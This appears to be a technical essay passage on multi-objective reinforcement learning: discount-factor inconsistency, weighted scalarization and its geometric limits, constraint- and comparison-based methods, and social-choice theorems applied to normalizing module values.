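The proof compares two plans for tomorrow, X and Y, that follow the same action today. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which objectives 1 and 2 favor X over Y tomorrow. The first two axioms imply that each value function equals today's reward plus a discounted value of tomorrow. The first and third imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values with fixed weights w₁ and w₂, plus a constant. The rewards for today's action cancel, and applying the two results in either order must give the same difference:

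$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,\big(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2\big)$$

The left side discounts each objective by its own factor before adding them, while the right side adds them first and discounts the sum by a single factor γ_Σ. If two plans have equal value under objective 2, so that Δ₂ = 0, but not under objective 1, the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ_Σ. A pair with equal value only under objective 1 gives γ₂ = γ_Σ. The two discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the fourth axiom, which lets them differ. The condition about three policies guarantees that such pairs exist. If one policy ranks between the other two under an objective, some random mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one under that objective, and the required odds can differ between objectives.

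If all the discount factors are equal, the equation holds for any weights, and an ordinary weighted sum satisfies the axioms. If they differ, at least one assumption must be dropped. Pitis notes that independence (the mixing condition in the first axiom) and dynamic consistency are both controversial among theorists. He keeps both and drops the hidden assumption that the weights depend on the agent's current state and not on its history.

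### Weights that shrink with time

Pitis fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first day. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values the agent gave them the day before, so it chooses work. The work objective's advantage grows each day, and the agent follows the best path.

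Remembering the whole history would make the number of states explode, but the repair needs only one extra number per objective, y_i, which starts at 1:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

The agent treats y_i as part of its state and multiplies objective i's weight by it. The theorem does not determine γ_Σ. Pitis suggests using the highest of the objectives' discount factors or choosing γ_Σ so that the weights always add up to 1, but he leaves the choice open as a normative question.

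This fixes the inconsistency by giving permanent priority to the plan made on the first day. With γ_Σ at 0.9, the play objective's weight falls to 0.3% of its original size after ten days. The same repair would be dangerous for the bunny. The wolf module's weight relative to the food module's would be multiplied by 0.9/0.99 at every step, falling below 1% of its original value after 50 steps, even though wolves would be just as deadly.

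Pitis offers two compromises for the first-day problem. One resets the weights every N steps, which makes the work-and-play agent play once in each N steps. The other, which he calls historical discounting, pulls the weights back toward their current starting values at each step, with a parameter η that sets how long old plans last. He tested it on an agent whose taste shifted gradually over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. With η = 0, the agent ignored its earlier plans, played for five steps and then played every tenth step. With η = 0.9, it played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. The whole path's value, as judged on the first day, was 2.635 with η = 0 and 3.105 with η = 0.9, against a maximum of 3.200. The designer has to choose η, so it becomes another weight, between the agent's earlier and later plans.

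### What economists found about patient and impatient people

Families and governments also have to combine preferences with different discount factors. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household of two people, Constantine with a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with 0.8, who share everything and maximize the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both offers are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they choose the 15. The household is biased toward the present even though each person's preferences are consistent over time.

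The more patient party's weight grows with the delay. At a delay of t days, the household discounts by 0.5ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ, so its two members have equal weight at t = 0. By day 10, the terms are about 0.001 and 0.107, and Patience, whose discount factor is 0.8, has 99% of the weight. The household's discount factor from one day to the next therefore rises from 0.65 at the start toward 0.8. Similarly, the work objective dominates the work-and-play agent's plans, while the play objective dominates the present, when the agent chooses.

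Jackson and Yariv show that rescaling each person's utility by 1 minus their discount factor changes the formula but leads to similar behavior. They also prove, more generally, that any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences is either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning that it follows one member's preferences. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), adds that non-dictatorial voting leads to cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In laboratory experiments where people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors, three quarters were present-biased and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

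Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this result assumes the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without that assumption, the group can stay consistent by shrinking each member's weight in proportion to that member's discount factor, which is the rule Pitis found. Millner and Heal give the example of twins, one impatient and one patient, who inherit a fortune. A consistent planner gives each twin half and never needs to revisit the decision. A planner who weights the twins equally at every date would find after ten years that the impatient twin had spent most of her share, and would want to transfer some of the other's savings to her. The consistent rule is attractive in this case because the inheritance gives the decision a natural starting date. An agent whose drives should matter as much next year as today has no such date, which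 favors fixed weights and accepting some inconsistency.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, derived the same mathematics from uncertainty about interest rates. He averaged over possible scenarios instead of people, weighting each by its probability times its discount factor at a given date, and proved that the weight of the scenario with the lowest rate approaches 1 as the date gets later. For example, if rates of 2% and 6% are equally likely, the 2% scenario has about 98% of the weight after a century. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no standard social preference generally supports Weitzman's rule. His objection concerns whether governments should use the rule, and doesn't affect the calculation of the weights.

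### Separate horizons in deep reinforcement learning

Deep learning agents often give curiosity a shorter horizon than the task. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used one value head for the game's reward, with γ = 0.999, and another for an exploration bonus, with γ = 0.99. The agent chose an action every four frames, so at 60 frames per second the horizons are about 67 and 7 seconds. Training added the two heads' advantages (how much better an action turned out than the head predicted), weighted 2 for the game and 1 for the bonus.

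The separate heads let the game's return stop at "game over" while the bonus's return continued into the next game, so that the agent would not become too cautious to explore. When both returns stopped at the end of a game and shared a discount factor, two heads did no better than one.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, Burda and colleagues greatly improved scores by raising the game reward's γ from 0.99 to 0.999. For a reward 500 steps away, this change raises the discounted value from 0.007 to 0.61. The agent can then anticipate distant rewards, but this reward's weight relative to the exploration bonus also grows by a factor of about 90. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Raising the bonus's γ to 0.999 as well lowered the scores. The larger size of the bonus returns probably doesn't explain that drop alone, because Burda and colleagues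 divided the bonus by a running standard deviation of its returns, which grows with the horizon.

With the chosen settings, the agent averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without the bonus. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, probably because such states were rare in its experience and still earned a bonus. It also rarely finished the first level, which requires saving two keys for the last doors instead of opening easier doors for an immediate reward. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh that reward.

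*When should agents explore?* (2021) describes an agent whose two heads have the same discount factor, 0.997, and the same method of scale normalization. When the agent explores for the bonus, the bonus head alone chooses the actions, so the relative size of the two rewards has no effect on each choice. The designer instead has to decide how often to give the bonus head control.

Research published in 2026 has mostly given several horizons to a single reward. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) trains five heads on the same reward with discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99 and adds their values with weights that depend on the state. The weights shift from the short-horizon heads to the long-horizon ones as confidence rises, where confidence measures how clearly one action looks better than the others. On a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method averaged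 203.6 steps per attempt, against 216.5 for both the best single discount factor and the same five heads with equal weights, so the gain came from the changing weights. On tasks where one horizon was enough, the method gave little benefit and sometimes did slightly worse.

In this method, reward scale can change the horizon because confidence depends on the gaps between action values relative to a fixed temperature. With two actions valued at 1.0 and 0.9 and the paper's temperature of 0.25, confidence is about 0.03, and the head with γ = 0.70 gets half the weight. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises confidence to 0.87 and cuts that head's weight to 4%, with most of the rest going to the heads with γ = 0.97 and 0.99. Albelaihi and Altahhan found that large changes in reward scale can noticeably affect performance, and they suggest adjusting the temperature to the scale.

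Samiei and colleagues instead have the agent learn the weights from experience. They were partly inspired by findings from 2025 that different dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates. The agent has a table of values for each discount factor, and a small network weights the tables in each state. They trained it on three tasks in sequence: collecting items, reaching a goal, and reaching a jackpot before it disappeared and then collecting smaller rewards. The agent scored about as well as the best single discount factor for each task and reached the jackpot in all ten runs, but in five of them the network gave more weight to discount factors that were poor choices for the third task.

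The network learns its weights by trying to predict undiscounted reward. The designers use the undiscounted total as the standard for every task, so they don't have to choose a horizon for each one. With several drives instead of one reward, this standard would still depend on the size and frequency of each drive's rewards.

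## Weights on objectives that share no common unit

A designer who finds that one drive's values are ten times too large can give that drive a weight of one tenth. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards, usually starts from weights like this one. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the field's standard terms. At each step the agent receives a reward vector with one number per objective, and a policy's result is the vector G of its discounted returns. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy's result dominates its own, and the results of all such policies make up the Pareto front.

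Linear scalarization turns the vector into a single number with one weight per objective:

$$\sum_i w_i\, G_i$$

If the objectives share a discount factor, weighting the returns is the same as weighting the rewards at every step. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the weighted reward, which explains much of the method's popularity.

### A weight is an exchange rate

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot. Its task reward might be the floor area it cleans, with penalties for energy use and motor force. Suppose the owner would accept using up to 2,000 joules to clean one more square meter. If a square meter has a weight of 1, a joule needs a weight of 0.0005.

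If an engineer now records energy in kilojoules, every energy reading becomes a thousand times smaller, so the weight must rise from 0.0005 to 0.5 to express the same priority. With the old weight, the robot would use up to 2,000 kilojoules per square meter. Many algorithms require the weights to add up to 1, which makes the conversion harder to see. The owner's priority is then 0.9995 for area and 0.0005 for energy in joules, but 0.67 and 0.33 in kilojoules. Equal weights of 0.5 treat a square meter as worth one joule or one kilojoule, depending on the unit, so they do not make the objectives equally important either.

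### What no weight can select

Suppose an agent can get three results on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and a compromise of (0.4, 0.4). With weights w₁ and w₂, the totals are w₁, w₂ and 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The larger weight is always at least half the sum of the two, so one of the extremes always beats the compromise. Rescaling the objectives doesn't change this, because multiplying the first objective by c is the same as replacing w₁ with c·w₁, and the argument holds for every pair of weights.

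The compromise lies below the straight line between the two extremes. Maximizing a weighted sum can select only results on the outer edge of the region enclosed by straight lines between them. Rescaling an objective doesn't move the compromise to that edge, because stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight. A compromise of (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line, and maximizing a weighted sum would select it whenever w₁ made up between 40% and 60% of the total weight.

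An agent that flips a coin between the extremes averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if policies may be random, linear weights can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal policy, meaning every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once. Even so, no linear weights single out the coin flip, because equal weights give it the same total as both extremes and any other weights favor one extreme. The coin flip is also a poor substitute for the compromise when every run matters. If the objectives are eating and avoiding the wolf, the bunny would starve on some days and meet the wolf on the others. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes between scoring a policy's average result and averaging the scores of its separate runs. If the score is the smaller of the two objectives, the coin flip gets 0.5 by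 the first method and 0 by the second, while the compromise gets 0.4 by both.

The limit also appears in trained agents. In the benchmark Deep Sea Treasure, an agent on a grid chooses between small treasures nearby and larger ones farther away, and loses a point for every step. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a version whose Pareto front curves inward, like the example above. Linear scalarization with 11 different weightings missed much of the front. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated results instead of one total, found most of it and settled after 60,000 steps, while the linear method kept learning until about 150,000.

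### Thresholds, rank orders and minimums

Nonlinear rules can select the compromise. The table shows which result each of four rules selects from the previous three and a fourth result, (0.7, 0.2), first in the original units and then with the second objective multiplied by ten. All selected results are listed in the original units.

| Rule | Original units | Second objective × 10 |
|---|---|---|
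| Largest sum with equal weights | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Lexicographic order: first objective, then second to break ties | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Threshold: largest first objective with the second at least 0.3 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2) |
| Largest minimum of the two objectives | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2) |

Lexicographic order uses only rankings, so scale doesn't affect it, but it uses the second objective only to break ties on the first. A threshold is in the units of its own objective, so if that objective's rewards are multiplied by 10, changing the threshold from 0.3 to 3 restores the original choice. The scale of the other objective never matters. Maximizing the smallest objective requires comparing them, so it depends on their relative scale as much as a weighted sum does. So does Chebyshev scalarization, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result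 is smallest. Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the objectives' gains, is unaffected by scale.

Thresholds and rank orders also prevent gains on one objective from offsetting failures on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that under a weighted sum, enough user satisfaction can make up for a breach of safety or privacy, and suggests constrained or lexicographic objectives for requirements that should not be negotiable.

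These rules are harder to learn with. A weighted return can be split into the immediate reward and a discounted remainder, as the Q-learning update requires, but a threshold on the total can't. Whether the bunny needs more food today depends on how much it has already eaten, which its current position doesn't show. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with random transitions in which the agent discards the action that misses the threshold and takes the fastest of those that meet it. The resulting policy is dominated, on average, by another available policy.

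### Whether one number is enough in principle

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. If it is true, the right exchange rates between drives always exist, even if nobody knows them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the hypothesis holds if and only if preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about discounting. The reward is then unique up to a positive scale factor, so the preferences fix the exchange rates between drives but not the overall scale.

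Their theorem takes preferences as given. Their example is an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Someone who cannot decide how much delay a safer ride is worth violates the first axiom, completeness, so the theorem provides no exchange rate for that person.

Constraints violate another axiom that Pitis's theorem assumes, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their order unchanged. In a simplified version of Bowling and colleagues' example, the goal is to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping average safety at or above 0. Option A gives a task reward of 1 and a safety of 0, and option B gives 3 and −1, so only A is allowed. Mixing each half and half with an option that gives 0 and 1 turns A into (0.5, 0.5) and B into (1.5, 0). Both are now allowed and B earns more task reward, so mixing has reversed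 the order.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the view that maximizing a single reward is the general method and that multi-objective learning is for special cases. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that a single reward can handle many drives. Fixed weights combine the drives into one number, and weights that depend on the situation can become part of the state. It objects that a biological drive sets a minimum that must be met, since body temperature or blood sugar outside certain limits is fatal. A large penalty for crossing a limit comes close to this, but with any finite penalty, enough food can still outweigh some risk of death.

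### MO-MPO: limits on influence instead of weights

Abdolmaleki and colleagues kept several objectives in one policy but replaced the weights with limits on how much each objective may change the policy. Their algorithm, MO-MPO (multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimization), repeats three steps:

1. It estimates a separate Q-function for each objective under the current policy, which avoids the error Russell and Zimdars found in Q-learning modules.
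2. For each objective k, it computes a new action distribution q_k that improves on the current policy for that objective alone. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, may not exceed a limit ε_k on average over the states.
3. It trains a single policy to match all these distributions as closely as possible, with a cap on the total change.

The second step has an exact solution:

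$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

The algorithm sets the temperature η_k so that the policy changes by the full allowance ε_k. Suppose the current policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the first is worth 0.4 more under some objective. With ε = 0.01, the temperature is about 1.4 and the first action's probability rises to 0.57. Multiplying all of this objective's rewards by twenty raises the gap to 8 and the temperature to about 28, so the probability is still 0.57. Reducing ε to 0.002 lowers the probability to 0.53.

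The first test of MO-MPO was a choice among three actions. Left was best for the second objective, right was best for the first, and up was a compromise. With balanced rewards, MO-MPO and a version of the same algorithm with ordinary weights learned similar policies. When the first objective's rewards were multiplied by 20, the weighted agent switched to right, even with weights of 0.1 for the first objective and 0.9 for the second. MO-MPO's choices stayed the same.

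In Deep Sea Treasure, MO-MPO found all ten points on the front, while the weighted version found eight with 101 evenly spaced weightings. With the treasure values in this version, better-chosen weights could probably find the other two, and the researchers expected this too. The result is therefore not evidence that MO-MPO avoids the geometric limit.

MO-MPO and the weighted version were also used to train a simulated humanoid to run while using little energy. MO-MPO reached a hypervolume of 7.1 million and the weighted version 6.4 million. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes, above a fixed reference point, that at least one trained policy matches or beats on every objective. When the energy penalty was made ten times larger, MO-MPO's agents still ran well but the weighted agents did not. The weights stayed the same in this test, so it shows the effect of not retuning them.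 Dividing the penalty's weight by ten would have restored the old priority.

On a simulated robot hand, MO-MPO's gains over the weighted version were small, and it had none in a task whose three objectives were aligned and had similar scales. In a motion-capture task with five objectives, the weighted version had the higher hypervolume, though mainly because of policies that gave one objective extreme priority. On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg gently, MO-MPO improved on both objectives throughout training, while the weighted agents first concentrated on one. However, each curve came from a single trained policy.

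### What the choice of ε still decides

An objective whose limit ε is 0 has no influence, and the ratios between the objectives' limits set their priorities. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent went for larger treasures as the treasure objective's ε rose from 0.5 to 1.5 times the time objective's. Abdolmaleki and colleagues advise giving a task a higher ε than its penalties, since an agent can minimize most penalties by not moving. They generally chose values between 0.001 and 0.1. Learning is unstable when the limits are too high and slow when they are too low. Designers still have to search for good values, and in the humanoid task the researchers tried 100 settings of the penalty's ε.

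The ε values set the objectives' relative influence on the policy, not a conversion rate between their units, such as joules per square meter. In the two-action example, suppose a second objective favors the other action and has the same ε. The best fit to the two distributions is their average, so the policy stays at half and half whether the second objective's gap is 0.01 or 100. In a real agent with many states, each objective has one temperature for all of them, so a wolf module still changes the policy more when the wolf is near than when it is far. But a module whose gaps are tiny everywhere gets as much average influence as one with the same ε whose gaps are large everywhere. The designer has to notice the module with tiny gaps and lower its ε by hand.

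### Applying the weights later in training

Ambadkar and colleagues keep linear weights but apply them at a different point in training. They build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. PPO uses a technique called clipping to stop pushing an action's probability further in one direction once it has moved more than a set proportion, here 20%, from its old value.

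Most multi-objective versions of PPO add the weighted advantages first and clip the total. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on another, with weights of 0.5 each, and has already become more than 20% more likely. The total is +0.05, which would make the action even more likely, so clipping removes the update. Ambadkar and colleagues' D³PO clips each objective separately and then applies the weights. This removes the first objective's update but keeps the second's −0.45, which makes the action less likely. As long as the probability is within the 20% limit, both methods produce the same update of +0.05.

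In the experiments, adding the advantages first canceled 50–65% of their total size, and the objectives' gradients pointed in opposing directions in 30–55% of training steps. But a weighted sum is supposed to let gains and losses partly cancel. By the designer's weights, if they are equal, an action that gains 1 on one objective and loses 0.9 on another is only slightly better than average. Beyond the limit, late weighting counts only the objectives that the action hurts, so it adds a priority on caution that the designer's weights don't include.

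D³PO also trains one network that takes the weights as an input, and an extra training term pushes it to behave differently when the weights differ. In the two-objective humanoid task, its hypervolume was 4.03 (in units of 100,000), against 2.08 for the best of five other methods. On a one-legged hopping robot the lead was smaller, 1.35 to 1.20. A shorter set of runs separated the effects of rescaling and late weighting:

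| Task | Add, then clip | Rescale each objective, add, then clip | Clip each objective, then weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

In the humanoid task, rescaling each objective's advantages produced about half of the improvement, so unequal scales caused much of the trouble there. In the other two tasks, late weighting produced most of the gain. Ambadkar and colleagues state that D³PO doesn't overcome the geometric limit of linear weights.

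Rescaling each objective separately also changes what the weights mean, because they then apply to each objective's typical variation instead of its original units. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) rejects this step because it would erase the relative scale of the reward terms. Its method divides all the advantages by one number, chosen so that their sum has a variance of 1, which keeps the ratios the designer set.

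### Learning the weights from comparisons

People can set the weights by comparing examples of behavior instead of writing down exchange rates. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) first learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, along with a policy that imitates the expert. It then trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards. From time to time, a judge sees two of the agent's runs and picks the better one. The algorithm updates a probability distribution over possible weights after each choice and continues training with the average weights.

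The update assumes that the judge's answers are noisy, and that the probability of preferring the first run depends on the difference D between the runs' weighted totals:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 10 gives more than 99.99%, so the scale of the rewards determines how much the algorithm learns from one answer. If the rewards are very large, a single answer, even a mistaken one, can rule out most of the possible weights. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the return that the imitating policy earns on it. One unit of any learned reward then equals what a good imitation of that expert earns, however hard the expert's task was.

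In a small grid world, a MORAL agent had to rescue six people and spend its remaining time at a fire extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, it rescued 5.8 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An earlier method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone needed 1,000 comparisons to rescue 5.6 people, and it spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL also had demonstrations and a ready-made reward for the extinguisher, and a program with fixed priorities answered the comparisons. In a larger world, replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased the error.

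In another test, the judge always preferred the run that broke more vases, but the agent learned to break fewer. Both experts had avoided vases, and non-negative weights cannot reverse a preference that all the rewards share. This protects against a malicious judge only if every learned reward discourages the harm.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, asked how much can be learned from comparisons when a person may also answer that two runs are equally good or incomparable. In their model, the person is more likely to prefer a run with a higher total across objectives, and more likely to call two runs incomparable the more the objectives disagree. A sensitivity constant sets how strongly disagreement counts.

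Suppose one run is better than another by 3 on speed and worse by 1 on safety. The differences total 2 and average 1, so speed deviates from the average by +2 and safety by −2. If a learning algorithm halves these deviations, the differences become +2 on speed and 0 on safety, which still total 2. If it also doubles the model's sensitivity to the deviations, the model predicts the same answers, so comparison data cannot distinguish the two versions.

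This ambiguity affects any weights that a designer applies later, except equal weights, which always give the right policy. With the halved deviations, weights of 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety act like true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1. Even a weight of 1 on speed acts like 0.75. If the algorithm had doubled the deviations instead, 0.9 and 0.1 would act like 1.3 and −0.3, and the agent would earn reward for being unsafe. Drago and colleagues avoid enlarged deviations by fixing the sensitivity at a value at least as high as the person's true one, which requires knowing an upper bound on it. The deviations can then only shrink, so some extreme trade-offs become unreachable.

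With two objectives, the comparisons also aren't enough to tell which learned objective is speed and which is safety. With three or more, infinitely many ways of mixing the objectives fit the answers equally well. For three objectives, Drago and colleagues prove that weights close to equal produce Pareto-optimal policies, while more extreme weights are only guaranteed to produce policies within a certain distance of a Pareto-optimal one. Asking people to compare runs on each objective separately, as some other methods do, would at least identify which objective is which.

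## Ways to normalize module values and what each treats as equal

Rescaling each objective's advantages separately, as in the humanoid experiment, is a form of normalization. A normalization rule replaces the arbitrary unit of a module's values with one computed from the values themselves, such as their range. Economists and philosophers have worked on such rules for decades because different people's utilities have no common unit. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied this work to agents by treating the modules as voters and the choice of an action as an election.

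### Five properties that no rule combines

A programmer who assembles an agent from modules written by different people would like the selection rule to have these properties:

| Property | Meaning | An agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any set of modules | Works only with modules that fit some restriction |
| Unanimity | If every module values A above B, so does the agent | May take an action that every module rates below another |
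| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The agent's ranking of A and B depends only on the modules' values for A and B | May switch between A and B when a third action appears or disappears |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying one module's values by a positive constant, or adding a constant, changes nothing | Needs a designer to put all rewards on one scale |
| Non-dictatorship | No single module always decides | Follows one module, or an arbitrator with its own reward |

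Bhat and colleagues showed that no rule has all five if there are three or more actions.

Independence and scale invariance together leave only the order in which each module ranks the actions. Suppose a module values A at 5 and B at 4. Subtracting 4 and multiplying by 1,000 turns these into 1,000 and 0, and under scale invariance the agent must choose as before. Under independence, the rule can't use a third action to tell a large gap from a small one. The rule therefore has to be a vote, and votes can produce cycles. If three modules rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two out of three favor A over B, B over C and C over A. Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of this kind fails this way for some set of rankings, unless it breaks unanimity or lets one voter decide everything.

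Simpkins and Isbell define scale invariance only as invariance to rescaling a module's values, but the theorem also needs invariance to adding a constant to them. If all values are positive and zero has a fixed meaning, an agent can rank actions by the product of the modules' values. Rescaling a module then leaves the ranking unchanged, and the other properties also hold.

Giving up universality can do little harm when the modules' values have a common structure. Suppose the actions are speeds, and each module's values fall steadily on either side of its best speed. With an odd number of modules, the median of their best speeds beats every other speed in a majority vote, and no cycle can arise. A programmer can't count on modules for food, fire and wolves having this structure. Giving up scale invariance leads back to summing raw values. Bhat and colleagues gave up non-dictatorship and argued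 for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that picks the action and whose own reward contains the exchange rates. Simpkins and Isbell follow this idea by training an arbitrator, as do Gupta, Anand and colleagues in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes agents whose modules represent moral theories, such as utilitarianism and a rule against causing harm. In its "Nash voting" method, each module gets the same budget of votes for an episode and learns when to use them. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that this method satisfies independence but not unanimity, because modules that learn separately can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them. A module with little at stake also used its votes as freely as one with a lot at stake, and an action that was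 every module's second choice could never win. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), modules bid for control in a similar way, with bids that reflect how urgent the current state is.

The normalization rules in the rest of this section give up independence, at least in Arrow's sense, or rely on a fixed zero point.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

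Pitis's impossibility proof relies on a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, about what a combined ranking must look like if it treats gambles consistently. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state his theorem for people, and it carries over to modules. It assumes that each module's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the agent's ranking does too. If every module rates gamble p at least as high as gamble q, the agent does the same, and strictly so if any module does. Each module also has some pair of gambles that it alone distinguishes. For any expected-value functions V and Vᵢ that represent these rankings, it follows that

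$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i\, V_i(p)$$

with unique positive weights wᵢ. The reason is short. Each value function is an average over a gamble's outcomes, so it is linear in the probabilities. Two gambles with the same value for every module must have the same value for the agent, so V depends only on the Vᵢ. A linear function of the Vᵢ is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine them. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy the axioms, and so do weights of 1 and 1,000. If the wolf module's values double, halving its weight leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected to reading the sum as a measure of total welfare, because a function that predicts someone's choices among gambles need not measure how much the outcomes matter to that person. Similarly, a food module's values rank gambles over meals but don't show how many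 meals a wolf attack is worth.

Pitis points out that in a reinforcement learning agent, the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore can't raise the wolf module's weight when the wolf comes near, so the module can gain influence only if its own action gaps grow. He also notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Modules trained by Q-learning in effect break this condition, because Q-learning computes each module's values as if that module will control the agent from the next step on.

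Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of rankings, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility result. A normalization rule specifies how the weights should change when a different module replaces one in the set, which the theorem does not.

### Three rules and four actions

Range normalization subtracts a module's lowest value and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest values. Variance normalization subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ. The Nash product multiplies the modules' gains over a default value d instead of adding them.

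$$\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a)-\min Q_i}{\max Q_i-\min Q_i} \qquad\quad \sum_i \frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} \qquad\quad \prod_i \big(Q_i(a)-d_i\big)$$

The first two rows of the table give the values of two hypothetical modules. The variance rows leave out the means, which add the same amount to every action, and the product uses a default of 0 for both modules.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
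| Module 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Range total | 1 | **1.05** | 1 | 0 |
| Variance total | **2.35** | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Nash product | 0 | **0.05** | 0 | 0 |
| Variance total without D | 2.17 | **2.23** | 2.12 | – |

Both modules' values have a range of 1, so range normalization doesn't change them and picks B. Module 1 has one high value and three low ones, so its population standard deviation is 0.426, compared with 0.5 for module 2. Dividing each module's values by its standard deviation makes the gap between A and B larger in module 1 than in module 2, so variance normalization picks A. Action D has a value of 0 in both modules, but removing it changes the standard deviations to 0.460 and 0.471, and variance normalization then picks B.

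### Equal distance from worst to best

Range normalization treats the distance between each module's worst and best option as equal. Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to independence, which no longer requires the combined ranking to ignore the strength of individual preferences.

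An earlier proof by Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows what each assumption contributes. It starts from a Pareto condition for groups. If two groups make up the whole society and each group's combined ranking puts p above q, the society's ranking must too. This makes each member's weight depend only on that member's values. Anonymity, the condition that swapping two members' preferences changes nothing, makes the weight formula the same for everyone. Adding a weak form of independence, which covers only extra options that everyone rates as equal to some gamble over the existing ones, leaves the inverse of the range as the only possible formula. Dhillon identifies anonymity as the axiom that makes members' values comparable.

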